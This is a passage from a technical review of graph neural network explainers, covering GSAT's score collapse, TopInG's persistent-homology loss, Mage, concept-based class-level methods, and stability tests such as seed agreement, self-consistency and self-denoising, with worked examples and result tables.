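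Results on other datasets fit this account. On BA-2Motifs, an easy task, Xin and colleagues found that GSAT's AUC fell from 98.85 with GIN to 91.12 with CINpp. Miao and colleagues found that it fell from 98.74 to 93.77 when they replaced GIN with PNA, another more expressive backbone. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, a much harder task, the same replacement raised GSAT's AUC from 71.97 to 88.66.

Complete collapse with every seed cannot explain GSAT's AUC of 75.98 on BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd with CINpp. A mixture of collapsed and perfect runs is also unlikely, because the standard deviation would be about 25 points, and the reported one is 7.09. Partial collapse is still possible, with most scores close to r but still weakly ordered. Xin and colleagues do not report the distribution of scores, which would show whether this happened.

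A tester should therefore plot the raw scores to see how many lie close to r. Pictures of explanations can hide a collapse. Miao and colleagues rescale the scores in each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which would make scores between 0.699 and 0.701 look decisive. Summary statistics can also be uninformative. In Chen and colleagues' results on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5, the edge scores had an entropy of 4.70 for both GSAT and GMT-sam, although the two methods' AUCs differed by 11 points.

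Another check is to set every score to r in the trained network. If accuracy barely changes, the classifier does not depend on the extractor. Chen and colleagues also describe a warm-up for GMT-sam. The warm-up starts with r as high as 1, uses a larger penalty and draws only one subgraph per pass. If a warm-up alone improves the explanations, collapse was probably part of the problem.

Removing the penalty altogether is riskier. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5, it lowered GSAT's AUC from 79.81 to 66.00 on GIN, but only from 83.34 to 82.01 on PNA.

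### Predicting from an averaged graph

Chen and colleagues attribute poor explanations to a different cause: many explainers predict once from a graph weighted by the edge scores α, instead of averaging the classifier's output f(S) over all possible subgraphs S. The average, which they call the subgraph multilinear extension, is

F(α; G) = Σ f(S) × (product of α over edges in S) × (product of 1 − α over edges not in S).

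Chen and colleagues prove that the two predictions differ even for a linear network with more than one round of message passing. The difference comes from messages that cross the same edge more than once, like the one that went from E to F and back in the triangle graph. Messages that never repeat an edge have the same average strength in both cases, because the edges are sampled independently. The published proof treats every message as if it crossed a single edge repeatedly, which overstates the error, but the conclusion holds because messages can always travel back along an edge.

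Non-linear networks can have larger errors. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, averaging the predictions for the sampled subgraphs correctly gives "house", while using the weighted graph gives "cycle". An extractor trained on such incorrect predictions gets misleading feedback about which edges matter.

The argument applies only partly to GSAT, which already uses one smoothed random sample in each training pass. Chen and colleagues show that GMT-sam with t samples has an error of at most ε for each class with probability at least 1 − exp(−tε²/4). For 100 samples and an error of 0.2, this lower bound is only 63%, although the actual error will usually be smaller.

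Chen and colleagues tested how much the predictions depend on the edge scores by replacing the scores with random ones with a similar mean and spread. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions changed two to three times less than those of the version that averages several samples. But partial collapse could produce the same result. If the original scores are nearly equal, the random ones will be too, and the predictions will hardly change.

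Results on varied rationales do not support the approximation error as the main cause. GMT-lin reduces this error, yet on GIN it scored 9 points below GSAT under the OR rule. GMT-sam, which Xin and colleagues left out, might do better. One could measure the error directly by averaging a trained classifier's predictions over a thousand sampled subgraphs and comparing the average with its prediction from the weighted graph. If the gap is largest for the combinations of motifs where the explanations are worst, the approximation is a plausible cause.

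### Changing the constraint, the prior and the backbone

The best evidence on causes comes from an experiment in which Xin and colleagues varied the constraint and the prior used in training on BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd. The constraint was either GSAT's information penalty or TopInG's topological term. The prior is the distribution that training pushes the edge scores towards. GSAT's prior is a single coin flip with probability r, and TopInG's is a mixture of two Gaussians centred at 0.25 and 0.75.

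| Backbone | Constraint | Prior | Accuracy (%) | Explanation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Information | Coin | 95.25 ± 1.60 | 76.02 ± 3.64 |
| GIN | None | Gaussian | 92.87 ± 1.88 | 85.28 ± 1.98 |
| GIN | Topological | None | 88.41 ± 1.51 | 87.88 ± 2.18 |
| GIN | Topological | Gaussian | 91.35 ± 1.83 | 88.74 ± 1.70 |
| CINpp | Information | Coin | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 75.98 ± 7.09 |
| CINpp | None | Gaussian | 88.84 ± 4.93 | 98.16 ± 1.25 |
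| CINpp | Topological | None | 91.83 ± 6.30 | 97.78 ± 1.54 |
| CINpp | Topological | Gaussian | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |

The Gaussian prior alone accounts for 9.3 points of TopInG's 12.7-point lead over GSAT on GIN and 22.2 points of its 24.0-point lead on CINpp. Xin and colleagues call this result surprising. The topological term alone does about as well, so neither component is essential for a high AUC on these data. On CINpp, using both components mainly improves accuracy.

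CINpp also raises the AUC by 10 to 13 points for every combination except GSAT's. GSAT's coin penalty may therefore keep the extractor from benefiting from a better backbone, which partial collapse would also do. The results fit less well with the idea that varied rationales require a topological method.

Xin and colleagues say that the Gaussian prior prevents collapse by sorting the scores into two clusters, but their formula does not require two clusters. It sums a separate penalty for each edge, so if the two distributions have the same width, the total is no higher with every edge at 0.75 than with half of them at 0.25. The prior does allow the scores to separate without a higher penalty, because an edge is penalized equally at 0.25 and 0.75, whereas GSAT's penalty with r = 0.7 is 0.43 nats at 0.25 and 0.01 nats at 0.75.

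The Gaussian prior also does not outperform GSAT on every dataset. On Benzene with GIN, it scored 86.08 alone, below GSAT's 91.57, and on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5, it scored 72.95, below GSAT's 74.49.

The experiment lacks a run with neither a constraint nor a prior. Both alternatives to GSAT remove its coin penalty, so the improvement could come from removing the penalty or from the terms they add. Training GSAT on BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd with β = 0 would show which. If its AUC rose to about 85 on GIN, the coin penalty would be the main cause of the poor explanations. If it stayed near 76 or fell, as it did on Spurious-Motif, the Gaussian prior and the topological term must themselves contribute to the improvement.

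## Explainers designed for varied rationales

Xin and colleagues built TopInG for data in which the rationale varies. Its training rewards the selected subgraphs for differing in structure from the parts left out, not for resembling other selected subgraphs in the same class, so a house in one graph and a grid in another can both qualify as rationales. Other researchers have searched a trained network for several motifs, added a separate channel for simple rules, or described a whole class instead of a single graph.

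### From edge scores to a filtration

TopInG's extractor gives every edge a score between 0 and 1. Starting with only the nodes and adding edges in order of decreasing score produces a sequence of growing graphs called a filtration, in which an edge with score s joins at time 1 − s. Persistent homology, a method from topology, records when each connected component and each cycle appears and how long it lasts. An edge between two components merges them, and an edge between two nodes already connected closes a cycle.

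For example, the edges of the triangle graph from the first section had scores of 0.9 (A–B), 0.8 (B–C and C–D), 0.4 (A–C), 0.3 (D–E) and 0.1 (E–F).

| Time | Edges added | Components | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A–B | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | B–C, C–D | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | A–C | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | D–E | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | E–F | 1 | 1 |

Each component and each cycle gets a bar that runs from the time it appears to the time it merges into another. Here five component bars end, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the sixth never ends. The cycle's bar starts at 0.6 and never ends. The set of bars is called a barcode. A cycle appears only when its lowest-scoring edge arrives, so raising the score of A–C from 0.4 to 0.8 would move the start of the cycle's bar from 0.6 to 0.2, while raising the score of A–B would not move it.

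To save computing time, Xin and colleagues score each node in their experiments and give each edge the lower or higher of its two end nodes' scores. This suits planted motifs, whose nodes all belong to the rationale, but it can't distinguish relevant from irrelevant edges among the same nodes.

### Rewarding a difference in structure

The topological term compares the high-scoring edges with the low-scoring ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the value in Xin and colleagues' proof, the scores above select the path A–B–C–D, which includes a tail edge and omits A–C. The next table compares this split with the correct one, counting all six nodes in both parts.

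| Selected edges | Components and cycles in the selected part | Components and cycles in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| A–B, B–C, A–C | 4 and 1 | 3 and 0 |

The two parts of the wrong split have identical counts, but both counts differ between the parts of the correct split, so the topological term favours swapping C–D for A–C. But selecting the tail instead of the triangle would produce the same difference, so the extractor needs the classification loss to learn which part to select.

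The full comparison also uses the timing of the bars. The bottleneck distance pairs bars from one barcode with bars from the other. A pair's mismatch is the larger of the differences between its start times and between its end times, and an unpaired bar's mismatch is half its length. The distance is the largest mismatch under the best pairing. If the lowest score in the triangle is 0.8 and bars without an end stop at time 1, the cycle's bar runs from 0.2 to 1. The tail has no cycle to pair it with, so the distance for cycles is 0.4. With a lowest score of 0.6, it would be 0.3. Anyone reimplementing the method should use half the length for unpaired bars, because the formula printed in Xin and colleagues' appendix would give 0.6 instead of 0.4 in the first example.

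TopInG applies this distance to the whole dataset. The topological discrepancy is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the selected parts of all graphs with the unselected parts. Computing it exactly is impractical, so training uses a lower bound built from eight learned functions. Each function turns a barcode into a number by adding up a contribution from every bar. Training computes the gap between each function's average over selected parts and its average over unselected parts, and an attention mechanism combines the two largest gaps.

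The complete loss is

prediction loss − α × topological discrepancy + β × prior penalty.

TopInG's prior, a mixture of two Gaussians centred at 0.25 and 0.75, is meant to sort the scores into two groups, but it may not do so at first. Both Gaussians start with a width of 0.25. If that is the standard deviation, an equal mixture has a single flat peak at 0.5, because the centres are exactly two standard deviations apart. Two peaks emerge only if training narrows the Gaussians, which a further penalty discourages. At a width of 0.1, the prior would penalise a score of 0.5 by 2.4 nats more than a score of 0.25 or 0.75. Anyone using TopInG should report the final widths, which would show whether the prior separated the scores.

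The classifier also receives the barcode features of both parts, including the unselected one, so it can still use information about an edge with a low score.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Under the theorem described earlier, the rationale is the unique optimum of TopInG's loss if it has fewer edges than the rest of the graph and no part of it is redundant. Xin and colleagues add that varied rationales do not affect this guarantee in theory, because it does not require rationales to be similar. Their reasoning holds up if one graph contains a house and another contains a grid, but not if one graph contains several motifs and any one of them is enough.

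The following analysis is not in the paper. It applies the published proof to the house-and-grid data. The proof has three steps:

1. The prediction loss reaches its minimum only if the selection contains the whole rationale.
2. Among such selections, the distance between component barcodes is proportional to |E| − 2|E_X|, where |E| is the number of edges in the graph and |E_X| is the number selected.
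3. A large enough weight on components makes this distance outweigh any difference in cycles.

The second step favours the smallest selection that preserves the label. In a graph of 48 edges, with one house, one grid and 30 other edges, selecting the house gives 48 − 12 = 36, while selecting both motifs gives 48 − 36 = 12. Under an OR rule both selections preserve the label, so the house alone is the better solution. Its AUC against the full annotation would be 0.667. An explainer that reached the optimum described by the proof would therefore score well below TopInG's 100 on the CINpp backbone.

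The theorem still does not hold if one motif is designated the rationale. If a graph has two house motifs, either one preserves the label, so the selection need not contain the designated one. The first step of the proof fails, and the optimum is no longer unique.

The condition on edge counts can fail too. Suppose the base has 28 edges, as in BA-HouseOrGrid, and one edge connects each motif to it. Two houses and two grids have 36 edges, more than the 32 in the rest of the graph. At n = 4, five of the 12 types of positive graph violate the condition.

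The second step also has a gap. The bottleneck distance depends only on the single largest mismatch, so ten unmatched bars of equal length are as far from an empty barcode as one of them would be. The distance therefore cannot be proportional to a number of edges or components. A distance that added up the mismatches would come closer to the published formula, but the number of components depends on cycles as well as edges. For example, a 3×3 grid has 12 edges, but only eight are needed to connect its nine nodes.

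TopInG's scores do not follow the theorem's conditions either. BA-HouseAndGrid fits the conditions well, since every positive graph needs both motifs and their 18 edges are a minority. TopInG scored 95.35 on that dataset with the GIN backbone, but it scored 100 with CINpp on BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd, where the conditions often fail.

A more likely reason for the high scores is that training uses the sum over bars instead of the bottleneck distance. If a graph has two houses and its base has few cycles, selecting only one house leaves the selected and unselected parts with similar numbers of cycles, which shrinks the gap between them, so selecting both houses gives a larger gap. TopInG also doesn't penalize the number of selected edges, so selecting a redundant motif incurs little penalty.

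When Xin and colleagues trained TopInG on BA-HouseGrid without the prior, it averaged an explanation AUC of 98.76 over five seeds but a prediction accuracy of 52.10%, close to guessing. This suggests that the topological term may find motifs because they look different from the base graph, whether or not they decide the label. A tester could check this by planting a decoy, such as a wheel, equally often in both classes. If TopInG ranks the wheel's edges as high as those of the houses and grids, it is marking unusual structure instead of the rationale.

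### Training time and the Mutag exception

On one RTX 4090 graphics card, a TopInG training epoch takes about half a minute on BA-2Motifs and about ten minutes on Spurious-Motif. TopInG converges within 20 epochs, so a full run on Spurious-Motif takes up to 200 minutes, or almost 17 hours for five seeds. Xin and colleagues consider the total competitive because earlier methods usually need 50 to 100 epochs. They give no epoch times for those methods, which would take as long overall if each epoch took two to four minutes.

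Xin and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to software that can't use the graphics card fully and has to keep moving data between the card's memory and the computer's main memory. The mathematics is a smaller obstacle, since computing a barcode for the components and cycles in a graph takes time of order n log n.

Tracking cycles is a weakness of TopInG on Mutag, because the annotated groups contain no cycles and the extra information is unrelated to the rationale. With CINpp, TopInG had an AUC of 96.38 and an accuracy of 92.92%. TopInG-0, a version without cycle features, reached an AUC of 99.40 and an accuracy of 95.18%. In the published comparison, only GMT-lin had a higher AUC (99.87), but the figures for the earlier explainers were obtained with GIN, while TopInG used CINpp.

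Xin and colleagues made this change after seeing the low score, and they knew the annotated groups. A user without annotated data would have to choose between the two versions by accuracy. The gain of 2.3 points is small compared with the original version's standard deviation of 7.02, so a user who compared only a few runs might easily choose the wrong version. The choice would be harder for rationales that mix rings with short chains, because neither version is obviously right for all of them.

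### Searching a trained network for several motifs

Mage, the post-hoc method from Bui and colleagues, looks for several connected groups of nodes at once. It builds on the Shapley value from game theory, which measures how much a node changes the output on average when it joins a random set of other nodes. Mage differs in two ways. If a set is disconnected, Mage runs the network on each connected piece separately and adds the outputs. It also scores pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. For nodes i and j and a set T, with f as the network's output, the interaction is

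f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T).

Averaging over many sets reveals redundant motifs that a single deletion would miss. As a simplified example, suppose a graph has three units, a house, a grid and the base that connects them, and the network outputs 1 if a house or a grid is present. Deleting the house from the full graph changes nothing. But if the units join one at a time, the house raises the output by 1 in four of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is 2/3, and the same is true of the grid. The base gets −1/3 because it sometimes connects two motifs that had each counted separately. The three values sum to 1, the output for the full graph.

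Mage then uses the pair scores to search for at most m non-overlapping connected groups, with at most M nodes in total, that have the largest combined interactions. Nodes of one house tend to have positive interactions, because the output rises only once the house is complete. An optimisation program finds the groups, and a setting determines how much weight negative interactions get. Bui and colleagues' main tests counted only positive interactions. When they included both kinds, Mage also marked a five-node cycle that they had planted in a grid graph and that may have pulled the prediction towards "house".

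Mage's performance depends more on scoring disconnected pieces separately than on requiring connected groups. On BA-2Motifs with the GCN backbone, its AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.787 when pair scores ignored the graph's connections, but only to 0.885 when the search no longer had to return connected groups. Mage also needed far fewer network queries than SubgraphX on a dataset of sentences, about 2,000 compared with 255,000.

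The limits m and M are harder to set when rationales vary. Both are upper limits, so the search can return fewer motifs, but Bui and colleagues took them from the annotation wherever one existed. For sentences without annotations, they allowed 30% of the nodes. In BA-HouseOrGrid-2Rnd with a base of 20 nodes, one house would make up 20% of its graph, and two houses and two grids would make up 58%. A 30% limit would allow 14 of the 48 nodes in the larger graph, just enough for one house and one grid. A fair test would set one limit for the whole dataset and report how the scores change as it rises.

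### Adding a channel for simple rules

Some labels depend on a property that no subgraph shows well. If a graph is positive when it has at least two red nodes, highlighting two of them doesn't show that any two would do, and highlighting all of them doesn't show the threshold. Azzolin and colleagues designed Dual-Channel GNNs for such cases. One channel is an ordinary intrinsic explainer. The other adds up the features of all nodes and applies a sparse linear rule, which a person can read as an inequality. A small network combines the two outputs, and all the parts train together.

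They tested the design on three synthetic datasets, removing each channel in turn after training. The table gives accuracy in percent with GSAT as the intrinsic explainer.

| Dataset | What decides the label | Both channels | Rule channel only | Subgraph channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | the more common colour | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| TopoFeature | a cycle and at least two red nodes | 100 | 50 | 60 |
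| GOODMotif | a motif | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The network relied on the appropriate channel in each case. On TopoFeature, the rule channel responded when a graph had at least two red nodes, so the subgraph channel could focus on the cycle. Results on altered data were less consistent. Adding the rule channel to SMGNN, another intrinsic explainer, raised accuracy from 55% to 93% on one altered version of TopoFeature but lowered it from 62% to 43% on one altered version of GOODMotif.

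This design would not by itself solve the house-or-grid problem. The rule channel adds up node features, so it cannot recognise a motif, and the subgraph channel is still trained to favour minimal sufficient subgraphs. The design is more useful for finding shortcuts. If every node has the same feature, the sum depends only on the number of nodes. A dual-channel network trained on BA-HouseOrGrid could then use its rule channel only for graph size, and heavy reliance on that channel would indicate a size shortcut. Azzolin and colleagues confirmed that a similar shortcut exists in AIDS, a dataset of molecules, where a rule about the number of nodes can classify the graphs perfectly.

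### Rules and concepts for a whole class

An OR rule is easier to state for a class than to show in one graph. For example, the rule "at least one house or at least one grid" covers every positive graph, including those with redundant motifs. Several recent designs produce class-level explanations, but most of their evidence on varied rationales concerns accuracy.

SymGraph, the model introduced in *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), produces rules in almost exactly this form. It assigns each node a pattern based on the shape and features of its surroundings, counts the patterns in a graph, and uses a decision tree to learn conditions on the counts. Each path through the tree joins its conditions with AND, and paths that lead to the same label are joined by OR. On BA-Multi-Shapes, whose labels depend on combinations of houses, grids and wheels, SymGraph, which is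 not a graph neural network, reached 97.5% accuracy after about ten seconds of training. LogiX-GIN, a graph neural network that also learns logical rules, reached 100% but took nearly an hour to train.

Accuracy does not show whether a rule's conditions correspond to whole motifs. A node's surroundings have to match a pattern in full, so the corner where a house joins the base can have a different pattern in each graph. SymGraph could still recognise the house by a node farther from the base, but the rule would cover only part of the house.

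A weighted rule is more flexible. In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a graph neural network first predicts how strongly each concept in a set is present, and a sparse linear layer turns these values into a label. The weights show how much each concept contributes. The concepts are the surroundings of single nodes, unrolled to a fixed depth, so a house would correspond to several of them.

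These explainers keep the concepts that individually carry the most information about the label, which suits some varied rationales better than others. Suppose half of the graphs are negative and the positive ones divide evenly between those with a house, those with a grid and those with both. A concept for the presence of a house then carries 0.46 of the label's one bit of information. But if a graph is positive when it has exactly one of the two motifs, and all four combinations are equally common, neither motif alone carries any information about the label, so the selection could discard both.

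*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes the Grid-House dataset as using the exclusive rule, although the dataset's original description uses an AND rule. If every graph contains at least one motif, the two descriptions differ only in which class is called positive. The paper's network divides each graph into a preset number of soft clusters, scores each cluster's importance, and predicts from the scores. It reached 89.5% accuracy on Grid-House, compared with 80.4% for a simpler concept network and 100% for a prototype method called GIP.

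Magister and colleagues tested the concepts by training a decision tree to predict the label from them. On Grid-House, the tree's accuracy was 57.4% with the concepts of all clusters and 82.3% when it also had the importance scores. (Their text gives 97.6% for Grid-House, but that figure is for the simpler Grid dataset.) Most of the useful information was therefore in the scores, which do not clearly separate the motifs. In a published example, the house and the grid share one cluster with an importance of 0.76, while clusters of base nodes score between 0.55 and 0.74. A user would see that the two motifs matter more than the base, but could not tell from the clusters that they are separate structures or how they combine.

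Learning a separate list of subgraphs for each class would avoid merging alternative rationales. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model named GraphOracle. The model collects subgraphs by random walks and measures how similar each graph's vector is to each subgraph's vector. It also learns a weight for every pairing of class and subgraph, so a house and a grid could both have a high weight for the same class.

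The random walks could be a weak point. They start only from the nodes with the most connections in each batch, and in a Barabási–Albert graph these usually belong to the base. The walks are nine or ten steps long, so they can cover a nine-node grid only if they reach it quickly and rarely revisit a node. On BA-2Motifs, GraphOracle's four highest-weighted subgraphs for each class included the correct motif, while the prototype methods ProtGNN and PGIB each missed one of the two. But each class has only one motif, so the result does not show whether GraphOracle would list both a house and a grid when either could produce the label.

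## Testing stability across seeds, repeated explanation and new data

Explanation AUC compares an explanation with an annotation. A stability test instead changes the seed, the input or the data, and checks whether the explanation or its score stays the same. Researchers have used four such tests on graph explainers:

| Test | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds | The random choices in training | Whether the explanation depends on chance |
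| Explain the explanation | The input, which is reweighted by the network's own edge scores | Whether an edge's score depends on the edges around it |
| Change the data generator | The number of motifs, or how often the base matches the label | Whether the explainer still finds the rationale |
| Train a new network on the explanations | The training objective, then the test data | Whether the highlighted nodes help prediction on unfamiliar graphs |

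### Retraining with new seeds

A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the graphs. A tester can change a post-hoc explainer's seed while keeping the network fixed. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) reports such a test, with five runs of GNNExplainer on the Tree-Grid dataset. The measure was the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges that appear in only one of two selections. The top six edges had an average SHD of 4.39 between runs, so two runs shared about 3.8 of their six edges on average. Because the network never changed, all of this disagreement came from the explainer.

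With an intrinsic explainer, a new seed produces a new network. Two networks that make predictions in different ways should have different explanations, so a difference between their explanations does not prove that either is wrong. But a chemist who retrains the network may get a different explanation for the same molecule.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, identify redundancy as the root cause of disagreement between explanations from different seeds. A weak penalty lets irrelevant edges keep high scores, and these edges vary from seed to seed. They trained ten networks for each explainer, including SMGNN, GSAT and a causal design called CAL.

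The penalty tends to be too weak for two reasons. Users often choose its weight by validation accuracy, which may not fall when an explanation contains a few extra edges. The graphs also differ, so no single weight suits them all. Varied rationales should make this mismatch worse, because a penalty mild enough for a graph with four houses and four grids could allow many irrelevant edges in the explanation of a graph with one house.

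Their remedy is an ensemble, which combines the edge scores of several trained networks. If an irrelevant edge scores 0.9 with one seed and 0.1 with four others, its average is 0.26, while a motif edge that scores 0.8 with every seed keeps that score. According to Paper Notes' *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, a web summary of a follow-up paper, ensembling cut SMGNN's SHD between seeds on Benzene from 16.06 to 8.55 and raised its explanation AUC from 84.38 to 91.38. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network.

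GSAT's results on Mutag also point to redundancy. Its AUC averaged 99.01 with a standard deviation of 0.31 across ten seeds, so nearly every network ranked the annotated edges at the top. But its SHD between seeds was 10.08, higher than on BA-2Motifs or Benzene, so the networks must have differed mainly in the edges that do not matter.

### Telling redundancy from a choice of motif

When the rationale can take several forms, networks trained with different seeds can also disagree because they select different sufficient motifs. For example, a graph labelled by the OR rule might contain one house, one grid and 30 base edges. If two networks both mark the house and each adds six base edges, with none in common, their SHD is 12. If one marks only the house and the other only the grid, their SHD is 18, although both selections are sufficient and neither contains an irrelevant edge.

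Ensembling has a different effect in the second case. If each network gives 0.9 to the motif it selects and 0.1 to everything else, the AUC against the full annotation is 0.667 for the network that selects the house and 0.833 for the one that selects the grid. Averaging their scores gives 0.5 to both motifs and 0.1 to the base, so the AUC is 1. The ensemble scores higher than either network, even though its explanation doesn't match what either one selected.

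With synthetic data, a tester can distinguish disagreement caused by redundant edges from disagreement caused by the choice of motif by counting disagreements on motif edges and base edges separately. In the example, redundancy produces 0 disagreements on motif edges and 12 on base edges, while the choice of motif produces 18 and 0. A second check is to use graphs with a single motif, where redundancy still causes disagreement but the choice of motif does not, provided both networks recognise both shapes. A third is to strengthen the size penalty, which should remove redundant edges but does not push the networks towards the same motif.

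A message-passing extractor is more likely to select one motif over another when the two are a house and a grid than when both are houses, because it gives nearly equal scores to identical copies. BA-2Motifs, Benzene and Mutag do not combine different shapes under one label, so the evidence that redundancy is the root cause does not yet extend to data like BA-HouseOrGrid.

### Explaining the explanation

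The second test needs only one trained network. The extractor scores the edges of the input graph, producing a list of scores M⁽¹⁾. The tester weights each edge by its score, passes the weighted graph through the same network, and gets a second list M⁽²⁾. Self-consistency is the distance between the two lists, for example the mean absolute difference. A distance of zero means the two explanations are identical.

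The table applies this to the triangle graph from the first section. The second-pass scores are invented for illustration.

| Edge | In the triangle? | First pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B–C | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A–C | yes | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C–D | no | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D–E | no | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| E–F | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The changes add up to 0.75, so the mean absolute difference is 0.125.

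The scores change because the weights alter the messages. In the simple network from the first section, one round of message passing brings C to 4 and D to 3. With the first-pass scores as weights, it brings C to only 3 and D to only 2.1. The extractor scores the edge C–D from the vectors of these two nodes, so its inputs change.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that the inconsistency occurs mostly on edges annotated as unimportant. They also turned the test into a training objective. After training the explainer as usual, they froze its encoder, which computes node vectors, and fine-tuned the extractor's scoring layers and the classifier with an added penalty on the difference between the two explanations, |M⁽¹⁾ − M⁽²⁾|. According to Paper Notes, this cut the distance between SMGNN's two explanations on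 BA-2Motifs from 16.87% to 1.84%.

Fine-tuning also increased agreement between seeds. These figures come from Paper Notes, whose AUCs for Benzene match those the researchers published later. Paper Notes does not state how many edges each SHD covers, so the ratios between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

| Explainer | SHD, BA-2Motifs | SHD, Benzene | SHD, Mutag | AUC, Benzene |
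|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 10.44 | 16.06 | 12.65 | 84.38 |
| SMGNN, ensemble | 4.99 | 8.55 | 6.21 | 91.38 |
| SMGNN, fine-tuned | 3.48 | 7.19 | 2.51 | 90.07 |
| SMGNN, both | 1.52 | 4.14 | 1.44 | 92.20 |
| GSAT | 4.58 | 6.93 | 10.08 | 90.66 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 2.73 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 92.80 |
| GSAT, both | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 93.53 |

Fine-tuning gave SMGNN a lower SHD than ensembling on all three datasets, but a slightly lower AUC on Benzene.

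The researchers present self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness. They argue that if the explanation contains what drives the prediction, the network should select it again when given the explanation as input. Even if that is true, a self-consistent explanation need not be faithful. An extractor that gives every edge a score of 1 returns the input unchanged, so its second explanation always equals its first. A GSAT network whose scores have all collapsed to r would also pass a self-consistency test.

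The graph attention network GAT, which has no size penalty, came close to the first case. After consistency fine-tuning on Mutag, its mean edge score rose from 88.66% to 99.99%, and its AUC fell from 91.71 to 81.79. Its SHD between seeds was 0.04, better than any other in the table. With a size penalty added, the mean edge score was 9.55% and the AUC was 98.30. Reports of self-consistency should therefore include the mean edge score.

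### Why some edges keep their scores

Weighting the graph changes the messages around almost every edge, but only some edges' scores change. In their paper on why self-inconsistency arises, Tai and colleagues propose that training sorts edges into three groups. Edges with a positive signal get high scores and edges with a negative signal get low ones, regardless of what surrounds them. Context-driven edges have no signal, so their scores depend on their neighbours. Important edges should have positive signals, while unimportant edges can belong to any group.

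Tai and colleagues suggest that the signals come from features of an edge's own end nodes. This cannot fully explain the results on BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have the same features and a house edge differs from a base edge only in its surroundings. Another possible cause is the function that converts the extractor's raw output to a score between 0 and 1, because it is nearly flat at both ends. A fall in raw output from 5 to 3 lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.95, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. Extreme scores would then be stable even if an edge's surroundings determined them. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three groups from behaviour and have not proved what causes the inconsistency.

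They use a budget argument to explain how the penalty affects the groups. Suppose a graph has 25 edges, six of them in a house, and the penalty limits the total score to K = 10. If the house edges average 0.95, they use 5.7 and leave 4.3 for the other 19. If those 19 were all context-driven and averaged 0.5, they would need 9.5, so training has to give most of them negative signals. If edges with negative signals average 0.05, at most seven of the 19 can remain context-driven. At K = 7 none can, and below K = 6.65 the house edges must lose score too.

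The formal version gives a condition under which the total stays within K with probability at least q:

K ≥ |E_p| μ_p + |E_n| μ_n + |E_c| (μ_c + ½√(q/(1 − q))).

The three terms cover positive-signal, negative-signal and context-driven edges. Here |E| is the number of edges in a group and μ is their average score. The condition is very loose. At q = 0.9, the square-root term adds 1.5 for every context-driven edge, although no edge can score more than 1. The argument from averages is therefore more useful than the guarantee.

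It also leads to an untested prediction about varied rationales. If every graph in a dataset has a similar budget relative to its size, the budget is larger than needed for a graph with one house and may be too small for a graph with four houses and four grids. Inconsistency should then appear on base edges in the first graph and on motif edges in the second. Reporting self-consistency separately for each combination of motifs could test this.

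### Correcting scores with a second pass

Tai and colleagues use the same inconsistency to correct explanations without further training. Their method, self-denoising, lowers each first-pass score m in proportion to its change Δ:

corrected score = max(0, (1 − ηΔ) × m).

The setting η controls the strength of the correction. In the triangle graph, the extractor wrongly ranks C–D, at 0.8, above A–C, at 0.4. With η = 1, C–D falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and A–C to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the order is still wrong. The correction reverses the order when η exceeds

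(0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.4 / 0.38 ≈ 1.05.

With η = 1.5, C–D scores 0.20 and A–C scores 0.37. All three triangle edges now outrank the tail, and the graph's AUC rises from 0.833 to 1.

A larger η does not always help, because it also lowers the scores of important but slightly unstable edges and gives the classifier graphs unlike those it was trained on. To choose η, Tai and colleagues retrain only the classifier on the corrected explanations for ten epochs and compare validation accuracy. They found that 0.5 or 1 usually works well.

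With GIN as the backbone, self-denoising raised the average AUC for all 16 combinations of four explainers and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for GAT on Benzene. GSAT's AUC on Benzene rose from 90.66 to 92.17. Fine-tuning raised it somewhat more, but self-denoising's extra pass adds only 4% to 6% to the computing time. With GraphSAGE and GatedGCN as backbones, GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs fell by 0.04 and 0.02 points, respectively.

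Self-denoising could make explanations worse when the rationale varies. It relies on irrelevant edges being less stable than relevant ones, but an extractor that scores houses highly may give a grid only moderate scores. Weighting the graph then weakens the messages inside the grid. If a grid edge falls from 0.6 to 0.3 on the second pass, the correction at η = 1 lowers it to 0.42, below a base edge that stays at 0.5. Before using self-denoising on such data, a tester should compare the recall of house edges and grid edges with and without it.

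### Changing the number of motifs

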